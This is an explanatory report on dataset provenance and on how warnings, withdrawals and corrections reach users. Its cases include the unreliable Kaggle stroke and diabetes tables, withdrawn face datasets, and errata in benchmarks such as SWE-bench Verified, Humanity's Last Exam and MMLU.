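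A processing step can also change a flaw without removing it. The obvious correction for the chest-pain codes in the UCI heart data is to reverse the order of all four. But in the Kaggle copy, where someone had already swapped the lowest and highest codes, this would correct the middle two and make the outer two wrong again. A warning that includes a fix therefore needs to specify which version of the data the fix works for.

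Flaws are harder to track through paraphrased and model-generated data. A paraphrase has a new checksum, so software cannot match it to the original, but a question with a wrong answer usually still has the wrong answer after someone rewords it. Other flaws may disappear, such as a "not" that gave away the label. It is safer to keep the warning until someone checks. For generated data, the lineage graph also needs arrows from both the examples that the developer used as seeds and the model that generated the text. NeurIPS advises authors to identify both, "even if the final dataset bears little surface resemblance to the original".

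Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model can pick up the larger one's mistakes without training on the data that caused them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes models used for distillation in its element on a model's origins, so a bill of materials can record which model the small one was distilled from. But if the larger model's developer has not disclosed its training data, the smaller model's record can only list that data as "unknown".

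### How much of the graph exists

MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata when it announced version 1.1. The Open Data Institute puts the number on Hugging Face alone at over 800,000. These counts don't measure how many datasets carry warnings. According to NeurIPS, Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate Croissant files automatically but fill in only the core fields, so the fields for biases and limitations stay empty unless the dataset's creator completes them. Private datasets are probably even less likely to have them completed. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues point out that making a Croissant file usually starts with uploading the data to a public platform, which is not feasible for restricted data or very large local collections.

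In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of the links between datasets. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and tried to identify the models, datasets and software libraries behind each one. Only 308 applications mentioned their datasets directly. To find more, they had a language model search the descriptions of applications and models for dataset names, and checked its answers by hand. This produced 2,406 datasets, and they report that 68 of them (2.8%) were linked to another dataset.

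It is not entirely clear what the 68 are. The paper describes them variously as chains in which one dataset derives from another, as additional datasets found through those chains, and as datasets with upstream or downstream "collections". On Hugging Face, a collection can be just a group of items that a user has put on one page, which does not show that any of them came from another. The largest collection in the study, Tulu 3 Datasets, has 32 members. If those count towards the 68, nearly half of the 68 come from a single release.

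Either way, the 2.8% includes only datasets for which the researchers could find a link, a limit they themselves blame on poor documentation. None of the chains they found had more than two levels, which is hard to believe of datasets in general, since people have copied and recopied collections like the heart data for decades. The true share of datasets with ancestors is probably much higher, and software can't detect most of those links.

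The records for models are much better, perhaps because Hugging Face's model pages typically state which model a developer started from. Of the 2,975 models that the applications used directly, 42.8% were fine-tuned versions of other models. Software could therefore already pass a mark from one model to its descendants in many cases, but a mark on the dataset where the flaw arose would rarely reach the models trained on it.

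There are also few marks to pass on. Ma and colleagues confirmed only 18 reports of dataset problems in the online discussions they searched, and two of those were about wrong labels. Their search terms, such as "toxicity" and "hallucination", would have missed many complaints about labels. In public databases, they found 1,229 known vulnerabilities in software libraries, and they call for a similar database for models and datasets. Such a database would give each flaw a single identifier, which the marking procedure requires for matching the same flaw in two places.

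### When everything has a warning

Complete records would produce too many warnings. Suppose a training mix has 32 sources, the number of datasets in the Tulu 3 collection, and each has an independent 10% chance of a known flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Almost every model trained on such a mix would carry a warning, and evaluators would soon stop looking at the warnings. In the data that Ma and colleagues collected, about 90% of 109,211 models trace back to 161 original models, so a warning on one popular original could spread to thousands of models derived from it.

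Experience with software libraries suggests that developers may not act on a warning even when they can easily find it. Library dependencies are comparatively easy to trace and vulnerabilities are public, yet 49% of the applications in the study relied on a library with a known vulnerability. About 70% of those could have reduced the risk by installing an existing update. Many of the applications in the study were probably hobby projects, since nearly two thirds had 50 likes or fewer, and a company with a security team might do better. Still, the developers could have looked up the warnings and often had a fix available, which is more than most users of a flawed dataset have.

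To reduce the number of warnings an evaluator sees first, a tool could compare the slice named in each mark with the slices in the planned test and show the overlapping marks first. This would be better than hiding flaws below a certain size. A 1% cutoff would hide the flaw in the example above, which affects 0.4% of the mix, even if all of the wrong labels were in Swahili and the evaluator was testing Swahili. Software can only compare slices if the data team has recorded them in a separate field, and in Croissant's current warning fields the slice would be mentioned within a sentence.

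## Copied, merged and withdrawn datasets

Lineage tools can only pass on a warning through links that someone has recorded. Without those links, users of a dataset depend on public warnings, the strongest of which is a withdrawal by the dataset's creators. Withdrawals are a good test of how widely a warning spreads because they attract far more attention than a note about noisy labels, yet many people keep using the data after it is withdrawn.

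### Why the warning does not arrive

Deleting a dataset from its home page leaves every other copy in place. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft deleted it. Datasets built from the original also stay up, often under other names. A researcher may know that Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M without realising that a newer dataset contains its images.

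Citations give readers little help in identifying the dataset a paper used. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) tried to identify the dataset researchers had used in 446 cases. They failed in 42 and had difficulty in about 50 more. Only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or other means of finding the data. Researchers usually cite the article that introduced a dataset, and that article stays the same when the creators correct or withdraw the data.

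Repositories could write to everyone who has downloaded a file. When Kaggle removes a dataset, it sends its reasons to the person who uploaded it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that a Kaggle representative did not answer a question about how users find out about removals.

Creators often learn by chance who is using their data. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how a journal asked the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a paper, and she could tell from the abstract that it used brain scans she had published four years earlier. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (2026), Wolsink describes how she came across three papers that used one of her datasets to test lie detection from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, even though the dataset contains no EEG.

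These creators were still paying attention to their datasets. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang et al., 2026) points out that upkeep falls almost entirely on the original creators, even though students graduate, researchers move on and grants end. After that, there may be nobody left to notice misuse or answer questions.

### Two Kaggle datasets behind 125 studies

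A 2026 case shows how far data of unknown origin can spread. It involves two tables of patient data on Kaggle, one for predicting stroke and one for predicting diabetes. The stroke table has 5,110 rows, each supposedly a patient, with columns such as body mass index, smoking status and whether the person had a stroke.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (BMC Medicine), Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked both tables against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. The tables met none of the nine items, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson is a doctoral student.

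Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unlikely in data from real patients. Gibson and colleagues could not verify that either table is authentic, although these patterns do not prove that someone made the data up.

Both possibilities undermine the models' test scores. If the patients are real but duplicated, a random split puts copies of the same patient in both the training and test sets. If someone invented the patients, a test on held-back rows measures only how well the model has learned the rules used to invent them.

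Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the two tables (124 in their February 2026 preprint). The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) reports that the studies came from 32 countries, and that 67% of those on stroke and 80% of those on diabetes made practical recommendations.

Some of the papers named a source for the stroke data, although the dataset came with none. Two cited clinics in Bangladesh, while others cited clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization or electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company. These accounts can't all be true. A reader given a specific but probably false source has less reason to ask where the data came from than a reader given none. One paper said the origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

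Eighty-six review articles then cited the models. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT and a co-author of the study, told Retraction Watch that this had "a kind of laundering effect", since very few people go back to look at the original papers. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a 2024 systematic review, lists a data source for 16 studies. Ten of them used data from Kaggle, though perhaps not always the suspect table.

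#### Clinical use and the question of harm

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been in clinical use, and a medical device patent cites one model. The evidence of use seems to come mainly from what researchers wrote about their own models. In Retraction Watch's examples, one article states that a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, another claims that its model successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third states that its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. Developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when The Medical Republic covered the study.

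There is no evidence so far that any of this harmed a patient. The study examined datasets and publications, not patients, so it could not have detected harm. It warns that poor predictions can lead doctors to withhold a needed treatment or give an unnecessary one. That concern is reasonable, but nobody has published how many patients the three models assessed or whether a doctor changed a decision because of one.

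#### Kaggle's reply and the journals' response

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its community to report where data come from. A spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the platform and said the datasets were suitable for benchmarking and development but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. Kaggle left the two tables online because they did not break its terms of service. When Gibson reported the misuse, a representative replied that Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data and that it was unclear what response Gibson wanted.

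Kaggle has a point, because a repository cannot control what people do with a file. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the provenance guidelines, agrees but thinks repositories should improve their documentation. Kaggle's defence depends on users being able to tell which data are synthetic, and the company leaves it to uploaders to say so. Uploaders have other incentives, because Kaggle rewards popular datasets with rankings and badges, which Barnett suspects people put on their CVs.

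By 10 July 2026, according to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables, just under 6% of the 125. Springer Nature, MDPI and Elsevier told Retraction Watch that they were investigating or would investigate, but they published only 31 of the 124 papers in the preprint. Retracting all 31 would still leave three quarters of the papers unretracted.

Some researchers have treated the data's popularity as evidence of its quality. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, an author of one paper defended the data by citing 25 other articles that had used it. The journal retracted that paper in April because its authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. In early July, another group posted a preprint that used the stroke table, and they justified the choice by noting that more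 than 100 articles had done the same. Retraction Watch reports that the group took that figure from the work in which Barnett and colleagues called the data unreliable.

### The stroke photographs are a different dataset

Barnett and Gibson also criticised a Kaggle collection of photographs, separate from the stroke table, that supposedly showed the faces of people who had had a stroke. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that a stroke does not cause, and others showed children or celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. A paper in Scientific Reports had used the collection to train a model meant to detect strokes in real time.

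Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but the company did not remove it. Barnett then traced four of the pictures to an article in the Journal of the Canadian Dental Association and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about the breach of copyright. By July Kaggle had taken the collection down, but the tabular stroke data stayed online.

The page for the photographs now returns a 404 error, so anyone who checks it before using an old copy will learn that the collection is gone, but not that its diagnoses are unreliable. Scientific Reports retracted the paper on 29 June and explained in its notice that the diagnoses are unconfirmed. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the same photographs.

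It is hard to tell how common such datasets are. Gibson first came across questionable data on Kaggle while looking for datasets for a doctorate, which is little evidence of how many others there are. Barnett's team is planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. *Copycats* (2024), an analysis of medical images on Kaggle and Hugging Face, concludes that the way these platforms are run does not ensure good documentation. The problem extends beyond stroke and diabetes. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports on more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no record of anyone's blood type.

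### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Peng and colleagues made the most careful count of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn, though it is several years old. They studied MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, whose creators withdrew them in 2019 after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. According to the investigators' page on the *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset*, DukeMTMC contained more than 14 hours of video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. It showed about 2,000 students walking to and from classes.

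Peng and colleagues listed papers that cited either dataset or anything derived from it, and read about a fifth of them. They also searched for surviving copies.

| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Still on two archive sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
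| Uses in papers from 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |
| Original web page | Filler text | Unreachable |

Scaling this up to all the papers gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. The true numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to find every derivative.

Researchers used DukeMTMC more often than MS-Celeb-1M, although the original DukeMTMC files seemed to have disappeared. Most of them were using derivatives, so removing the original did little to restrict access to the data. The most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images cropped from the video and is used to test whether software can recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras.

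Neither creator had clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and put no explanation on the dataset's page. The lead creator of DukeMTMC apologised and took full responsibility in a letter quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). But the Chronicle is a student newspaper, and researchers in China, the heaviest users of the data, were unlikely to read it.

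The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the data, but only three repeated that condition.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using it on 10 December 2022, and compared this with the earlier 21. But the drop is weak evidence that people stopped using it, because the two searches used different methods. The later one searched Google for the dataset's name and would have missed projects that use a derivative under another name.

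These cases are an imperfect guide to what happens with other data flaws. The creators withdrew the face datasets over privacy and consent, and models trained on them still work as well as before. Researchers have a more selfish reason to avoid data with wrong labels, which can make their own models worse. But few label errors lead to an international newspaper investigation, so warnings about them are easier to miss.

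### A clear notice and a reissue

In 2020, an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the labels in Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the internet, included racist and misogynist slurs. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the auditors had recommended removing the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do with its own. The creators of Tiny Images instead withdrew the whole dataset, because the images were too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones. They published their reasons on the dataset's page and asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that creators had removed or changed, and found such a request only for Tiny Images.

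Researchers continued to use and cite Tiny Images after it was withdrawn. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test sets drawn from it, also remained in use. Their continued use may be harmless, since the ten categories in CIFAR-10 are things like ships and frogs. But users can't know whether the reason for the withdrawal applies to a derivative until someone checks it, and Luccioni and colleagues found that nobody was doing this systematically. Many people also kept using the original CIFAR test sets after other researchers found that up to 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data and released a repaired version.

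Some critics of a dataset oppose withdrawing it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the image collection LAION-400M, found misogynistic and pornographic material, but argues that closing datasets after an audit is "often a step backwards". Outsiders can then no longer study the problem, while companies' similar private collections remain hidden. The audit favours a stricter licence. That seems optimistic given how little the MS-Celeb-1M licence restrained anyone, but the argument about access is strong. Someone evaluating a model trained on withdrawn data may need that data to work out what the model learned.

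LAION-5B is a dataset of links to images and their captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. People who had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the same links. Unlike a deletion, a reissue gives users a replacement, but it cannot change models that developers have already trained on the old version.

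### What the remedies can reach

Researchers have proposed better ways to handle dataset withdrawals since at least 2021, when Luccioni and colleagues set out a full procedure. The main remedies reach different people.

| Remedy | Who sees the warning | Who can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tombstone page, which stays up after the data go | Visitors to the original page | People who hold a copy or a derivative |
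| Persistent identifier | Readers who follow it from a citation | Readers of papers that give only the dataset's name |
| Deprecation notice with reasons | Anyone who finds the notice, including users of the derivatives it lists | People who never look for one |
| Notice to past users and citing authors | Registered downloaders and published researchers | Anonymous downloaders and most companies |
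| Journal check | Authors who submit a paper | Anyone who does not publish |

**Tombstone pages** have the longest track record. Tiny Images had a good one, but people kept using the data. MegaFace, a face dataset, also kept a page, which explained that the project had met its goals and that upkeep was a burden. The page didn't mention that a newspaper had recently suggested the dataset might break an Illinois privacy law. Data catalogues can make such pages routine. LNDS's *Deprecate datasets*, a guide from Luxembourg's national data service, lets catalogue managers mark a dataset as unsuitable for new analyses while keeping its record.

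A persistent identifier such as a DOI, the code that journals assign to articles, links to a record that its owner can update. If a paper cites a dataset by its DOI, a reader who follows the link years later can find a warning added since. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that repositories use the DOI's page for a standard report on why the creators withdrew the data. Machine-learning researchers rarely use DOIs for datasets. Luccioni and colleagues cite a finding that about 3% of computer-vision datasets use DOIs, and none of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had one.

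Luccioni and colleagues designed a deprecation notice that states the reasons, the timetable, how to appeal, who may still have access and which derivatives the problem affects. In the DukeMTMC case, the list of derivatives would have been the most useful part. Luccioni and colleagues allow creators to be vague about legal reasons, since an admission could expose them to a lawsuit, but this would weaken the notice where readers most need detail. Their worked example is a fictional dataset called FaceFeels. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) extends the idea to abandoned test sets by letting government agencies or industry groups publish the notice when no creator remains to do so.

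**Notices to individual users** require a list of those users. The imaginary FaceFeels lab can email everyone because it made them apply with a university address. Kaggle users have accounts, so Kaggle could presumably do something similar. Contacting a published paper's authors requires no such list, and it has had some results. Wolsink's public comment led within three days to a decision to retract. The PubPeer comments by Gibson and Barnett also led to retractions, but more slowly and for only a small share of the papers. A creator who can state that a dataset contains no EEG has an easier case to make than an outsider who can only show that the data's origin is unknown.

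**Journal checks** can work before or after publication. Retractions often come too late to stop reviews from citing the paper, and researchers in many fields keep citing retracted articles. Luccioni and colleagues want conferences to make authors confirm before publication that they have not used withdrawn data. Peng and colleagues noted in 2021 that NeurIPS already had ethics guidelines on datasets, but there is no good measure of how many submissions such rules have changed. Written policies are not enough on their own. PLOS, which has adopted stricter data-quality rules, published at least one of the 125 stroke and diabetes models, though possibly before the rules took effect.

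Checking where the data came from would probably have stopped more of the 125 studies than a list of withdrawn datasets, because Kaggle never withdrew either table. Several retraction notices give as a reason that the authors could not establish the source or validity of the data. An editor could have asked about both before publication, even without knowing that anyone had raised a concern.

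## How corrections to faulty test sets reach the people who use them

An evaluator who uses a flawed test set already has the faulty data and doesn't need a lineage graph to find it. Many people test on the same items, so someone eventually notices the mistake. Everyone else takes much longer to stop using the faulty version, as happened with three well-known tests of language models.

### SWE-bench Verified

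SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and it passes only if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. A badly written test can reject a fix that works.

OpenAI found that many tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, had vague descriptions or unfair tests that could reject correct fixes. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released 500 approved tasks as SWE-bench Verified. In July 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reported that SWE-bench Verified had the opposite fault, with too few tests to catch some wrong fixes.

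OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task's tests, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for requirements missing from the description. One of these descriptions covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

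The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that could pass none of them would score at most 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The true rate may be higher than 16.4%, because the audit left out 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests evidently accept some fixes, but they may also accept wrong ones.

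Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

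Eighteen months after releasing the version meant to fix the problem, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to do the same and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because its models compete on this benchmark, but it was also admitting that its own clean-up had missed a great deal. The announcement describes a few of the 82 faulty tasks but doesn't list them all, so evaluators can't easily drop them and keep the rest.

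### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) accepted experts' questions only if leading models failed them. Reviewers then spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

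A filter that keeps only the questions models fail tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, that models never match a wrong key, and that they get 80% of the other questions right. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so about 21% of the final set is faulty.

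FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, noticed the errors while testing its agents on HLE. In July 2025 it estimated that published research directly contradicts the answers to 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

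Phan and colleagues, who made the test set, replied in September with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. Most of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from how many dissenting reviewers it takes to flag a question. They put the disagreement rate for the whole public question set at 15.4%. Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, but these rates matter more as scores rise, because faulty questions then make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures.

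Several versions of HLE already existed by the time of the audit. Phan and colleagues described 3,000 questions in January 2025, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* ranks models on 2,700, and the later leaderboard from Scale AI uses 2,500. Scale AI had removed questions that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve, so the latest set may include questions missing from the earlier ones. Keeping the preview results on a separate page at least prevents readers from accidentally comparing scores across versions.

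In their reply, the makers also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating in response to complaints. Because its questions will change, a score on it will mean little without a date or version number.

### MMLU-Redux

The correction to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, came almost four years after the exam's release in September 2020. In June 2024, Gema and colleagues published *Are We Done with MMLU?*, which estimated that 6.49% of the questions are faulty. They also released MMLU-Redux, a sample of 3,000 questions that they had checked by hand and later expanded to 5,700, or 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had one.

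Some developers reported scores on MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU questions that had been checked for errors. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Redux, while OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of GPT-4.1 gave only the MMLU score. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so switching to the checked sample also meant using a much smaller test.

By then MMLU was becoming too easy anyway. Phan and colleagues noted in January 2025 that models were scoring over 90%. With a 6.49% error rate, a model that never repeats the answer key's mistakes can score at most about 93.5%. They gave the high scores as a reason to write a harder exam to succeed MMLU, but the new exam turned out to have a higher rate of disputed answers.

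### From a complaint to a new version

A correction often starts in an issue tracker, a public list of user-reported problems. If a maintainer agrees with a complaint, they correct the file and, ideally, give it a new version number and list the change in the errata. These steps don't update the copies that people already have.

Many evaluators run benchmarks with software that downloads the data and calculates the scores. They often "pin" the data, meaning they set the software to use the same version every time. Pinning makes results repeatable, but it also means evaluators keep using data with known mistakes until someone changes the pin.

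Epoch AI's page on its own runs of SWE-bench Verified is a good example of telling readers about changes to a test. Epoch builds the tasks from SWE-bench version 2.1.0, gives its own setup a separate version number and keeps a dated log of changes. On 12 February 2026, it upgraded the tools, environments and token limits that models work with. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch retested key models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new setup. Without the version number, readers could have attributed the higher scores to better models rather than to the upgrade.

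A leaderboard that copies scores from developers' announcements has no such protection. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Developers commonly left tasks out because the tasks would not run reliably. A model that solves 360 of 477 tasks scores 75.5%. On all 500, it would score between 72.0% and 76.6%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. The real effect is probably smaller, because the missing tasks are unlikely to be all solvable or all impossible, but it could still change the order of two models with close scores.

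Sometimes the scoring code needs correcting as well as the data. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of a molecule's fragments. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) found evaluation problems in at least 17 of the 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year. Some problems involved leakage or shortcuts, and others were programming bugs or differences in how researchers calculated a score. The paper's recommendations went into version 1.5 of the benchmark's software, so researchers who install the update get the corrections even if they never read the paper, though they still have to state which version they used.

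### An audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets

Drug-discovery benchmarks test how well models predict the properties of molecules, such as how quickly the liver clears them. Two popular collections are MoleculeNet and the Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC). *WelQrate* (2024) reported faults in both, including duplicates and the same molecule written in different ways. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), published 17 months later, describes MoleculeNet as the de facto standard and lists its shortcomings, including invalid structures.

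*Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber, July 2026) applied one set of automatic checks to 51 datasets from these and other collections. Most had some molecules in both the training and test data. The highest rate, 4.95%, was in a TDC dataset on liver clearance. Severe conflicts, where the same molecule has very different labels in the training and test data, were rarer and peaked at 0.74% in a MoleculeNet dataset on toxicity. A flag does not always mean an error. In datasets that pair drugs with proteins, for example, a drug may bind to one protein and not another, so two different labels can both be right.

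The researchers also examined whether the flaws affect which method ranks first. They trained several models on 28 of the datasets, kept each model's predictions fixed and changed only which test molecules counted towards the score. Of the test molecules, 59.2% passed every check. Most of the others were close relatives of training molecules, which makes them easier to predict but is not a mistake. Only 1.3% were exact copies of training molecules, and 0.9% had duplicate or conflicting labels.

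When only the clean molecules counted, the original winner stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets. Rankings were much less stable when the researchers instead gave more weight to molecules with conflicting labels. They could do this in 14 datasets, and in 12 of those the original winner came first less than half the time.

Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that the flaws can change which algorithms seem to work best. That is accurate, but removing the faulty items usually did not change which ones did best. Schuh and colleagues also compared only a few standard kinds of model that they had trained themselves, not the entries on public leaderboards. Rankings also shifted with random selections of test molecules, so chance may explain some of the five changes that did occur.

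### Why corrections stall

The most common reason to keep a faulty test set is that scores on a corrected one cannot be compared with older scores. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, checked the models that held the top three places on each of TDC's 22 leaderboards. They deliberately left possible duplicates and noisy labels in the data because removing them would have broken the comparison with published scores. This made sense for a study of whether those scores can be reproduced, but anyone who wants a place on a leaderboard has the same reason to leave the faults in.

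Researchers can know about the flaws, disclose them and still use the data. *Monroe* (August 2026), a paper on a model that predicts molecular properties, reports that benchmarks for this task often contain conflicting duplicates and that TDC contains chemically incorrect structures. It acknowledges that these criticisms apply to part of its own evaluation. Disclosing the flaws is better than omitting them, but readers still cannot tell how much the scores depend on the faulty items.

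Keeping new scores comparable with old ones is a weaker reason to keep using a faulty test set than it seems. If developers published their models' answers to each test item, anyone could drop the faulty items and recalculate the old scores without running the models again. Schuh and colleagues did essentially this with their own models. Old scores can also be recalculated this way when a correction changes only the recorded answer. If a correction rewrites the question, somebody has to run the old models again, and some may no longer be available.

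A correction is easier to overlook when it comes from another user of the benchmark. The 2025 paper on SlideChat, a model that answers questions about microscope slides of tissue, acknowledged that the model's training data overlapped with a test called WSI-VQA and reported a score on a filtered version of the test. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the developers of five later models, only four of which it names, reported scores on the unfiltered test without mentioning the overlap. The developers presented these scores as evidence of how their models handle unfamiliar data.

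Sometimes the corrected data are available under another name. German Credit, a set of bank records that UCI has hosted since 1994, has mixed-up or wrong descriptions for eight variables. The customers it lists as homeowners were renting. Groemping traced the original papers, worked out the right codes and donated a corrected version in 2019, as *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recounts. Because the new version is called South German Credit, someone who searches for the dataset named in an older paper can easily get the faulty one.

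Disputes also slow corrections. FutureHouse and the HLE team could not agree on how many answers were wrong or which ones. A maintainer who accepts every complaint may replace a correct answer with a common mistake. Checking each complaint properly takes an expert's time, and experts may be hard to find once the original team has moved on.

### What benchmark repositories could do

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* argues that the sites hosting these datasets are well placed to get corrections to users. They could assign a new version number whenever a file changes and explain what changed and why. They could also require a named contact for each dataset and collect users' error reports in one place. As an example of what happens without these measures, the paper cites Iris, a classic set of flower measurements. Several versions with different values for a few of the flowers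 circulated for years, so published results on Iris are not necessarily comparable.

General repositories would find it harder to judge whether a correction is right, because they host data from many fields and rarely have a chemist or a lawyer available to settle a dispute. Some, such as Zenodo and Mendeley, see their job as storing data, not reviewing it. The paper suggests recruiting volunteer curators who would find expert reviewers, much as journal editors do, but says it is unclear what would motivate people to take part.

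Repositories could start by numbering the versions of each test set and naming a contact person, since neither requires subject expertise. Those that run leaderboards could also record which version produced each score. Koleiev and colleagues call for strict versioning of this kind. Storing a checksum with each score would also identify the exact file used. A leaderboard could then separate old and new results automatically, and a repository could warn everyone whose score came from a faulty file.

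### What an evaluator should state

An evaluator can do much of this without waiting for the repositories. A test result should come with at least five pieces of information, and Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified includes most of them.

| What to state | Example from SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Version of the test data and scoring software | SWE-bench 2.1.0, with Epoch's own setup at version 2.0.3 |
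| Date of the run, and of the last check for corrections | Epoch dates each change to its setup; a report should also date the run |
| Known errata | Epoch labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives its earlier error estimate of 5–10%; OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks |
| Items excluded or changed, and why | 16 tasks that do not run reliably on Epoch's systems; one more has an amended list of tests |
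| Score with and without the excluded items | GPT-5 Mini: 59.9% with them, 59.8% without |

The last row is reassuring about the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out, but it gives no information about the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. An evaluator would need the full list and a second pair of scores to learn about those.

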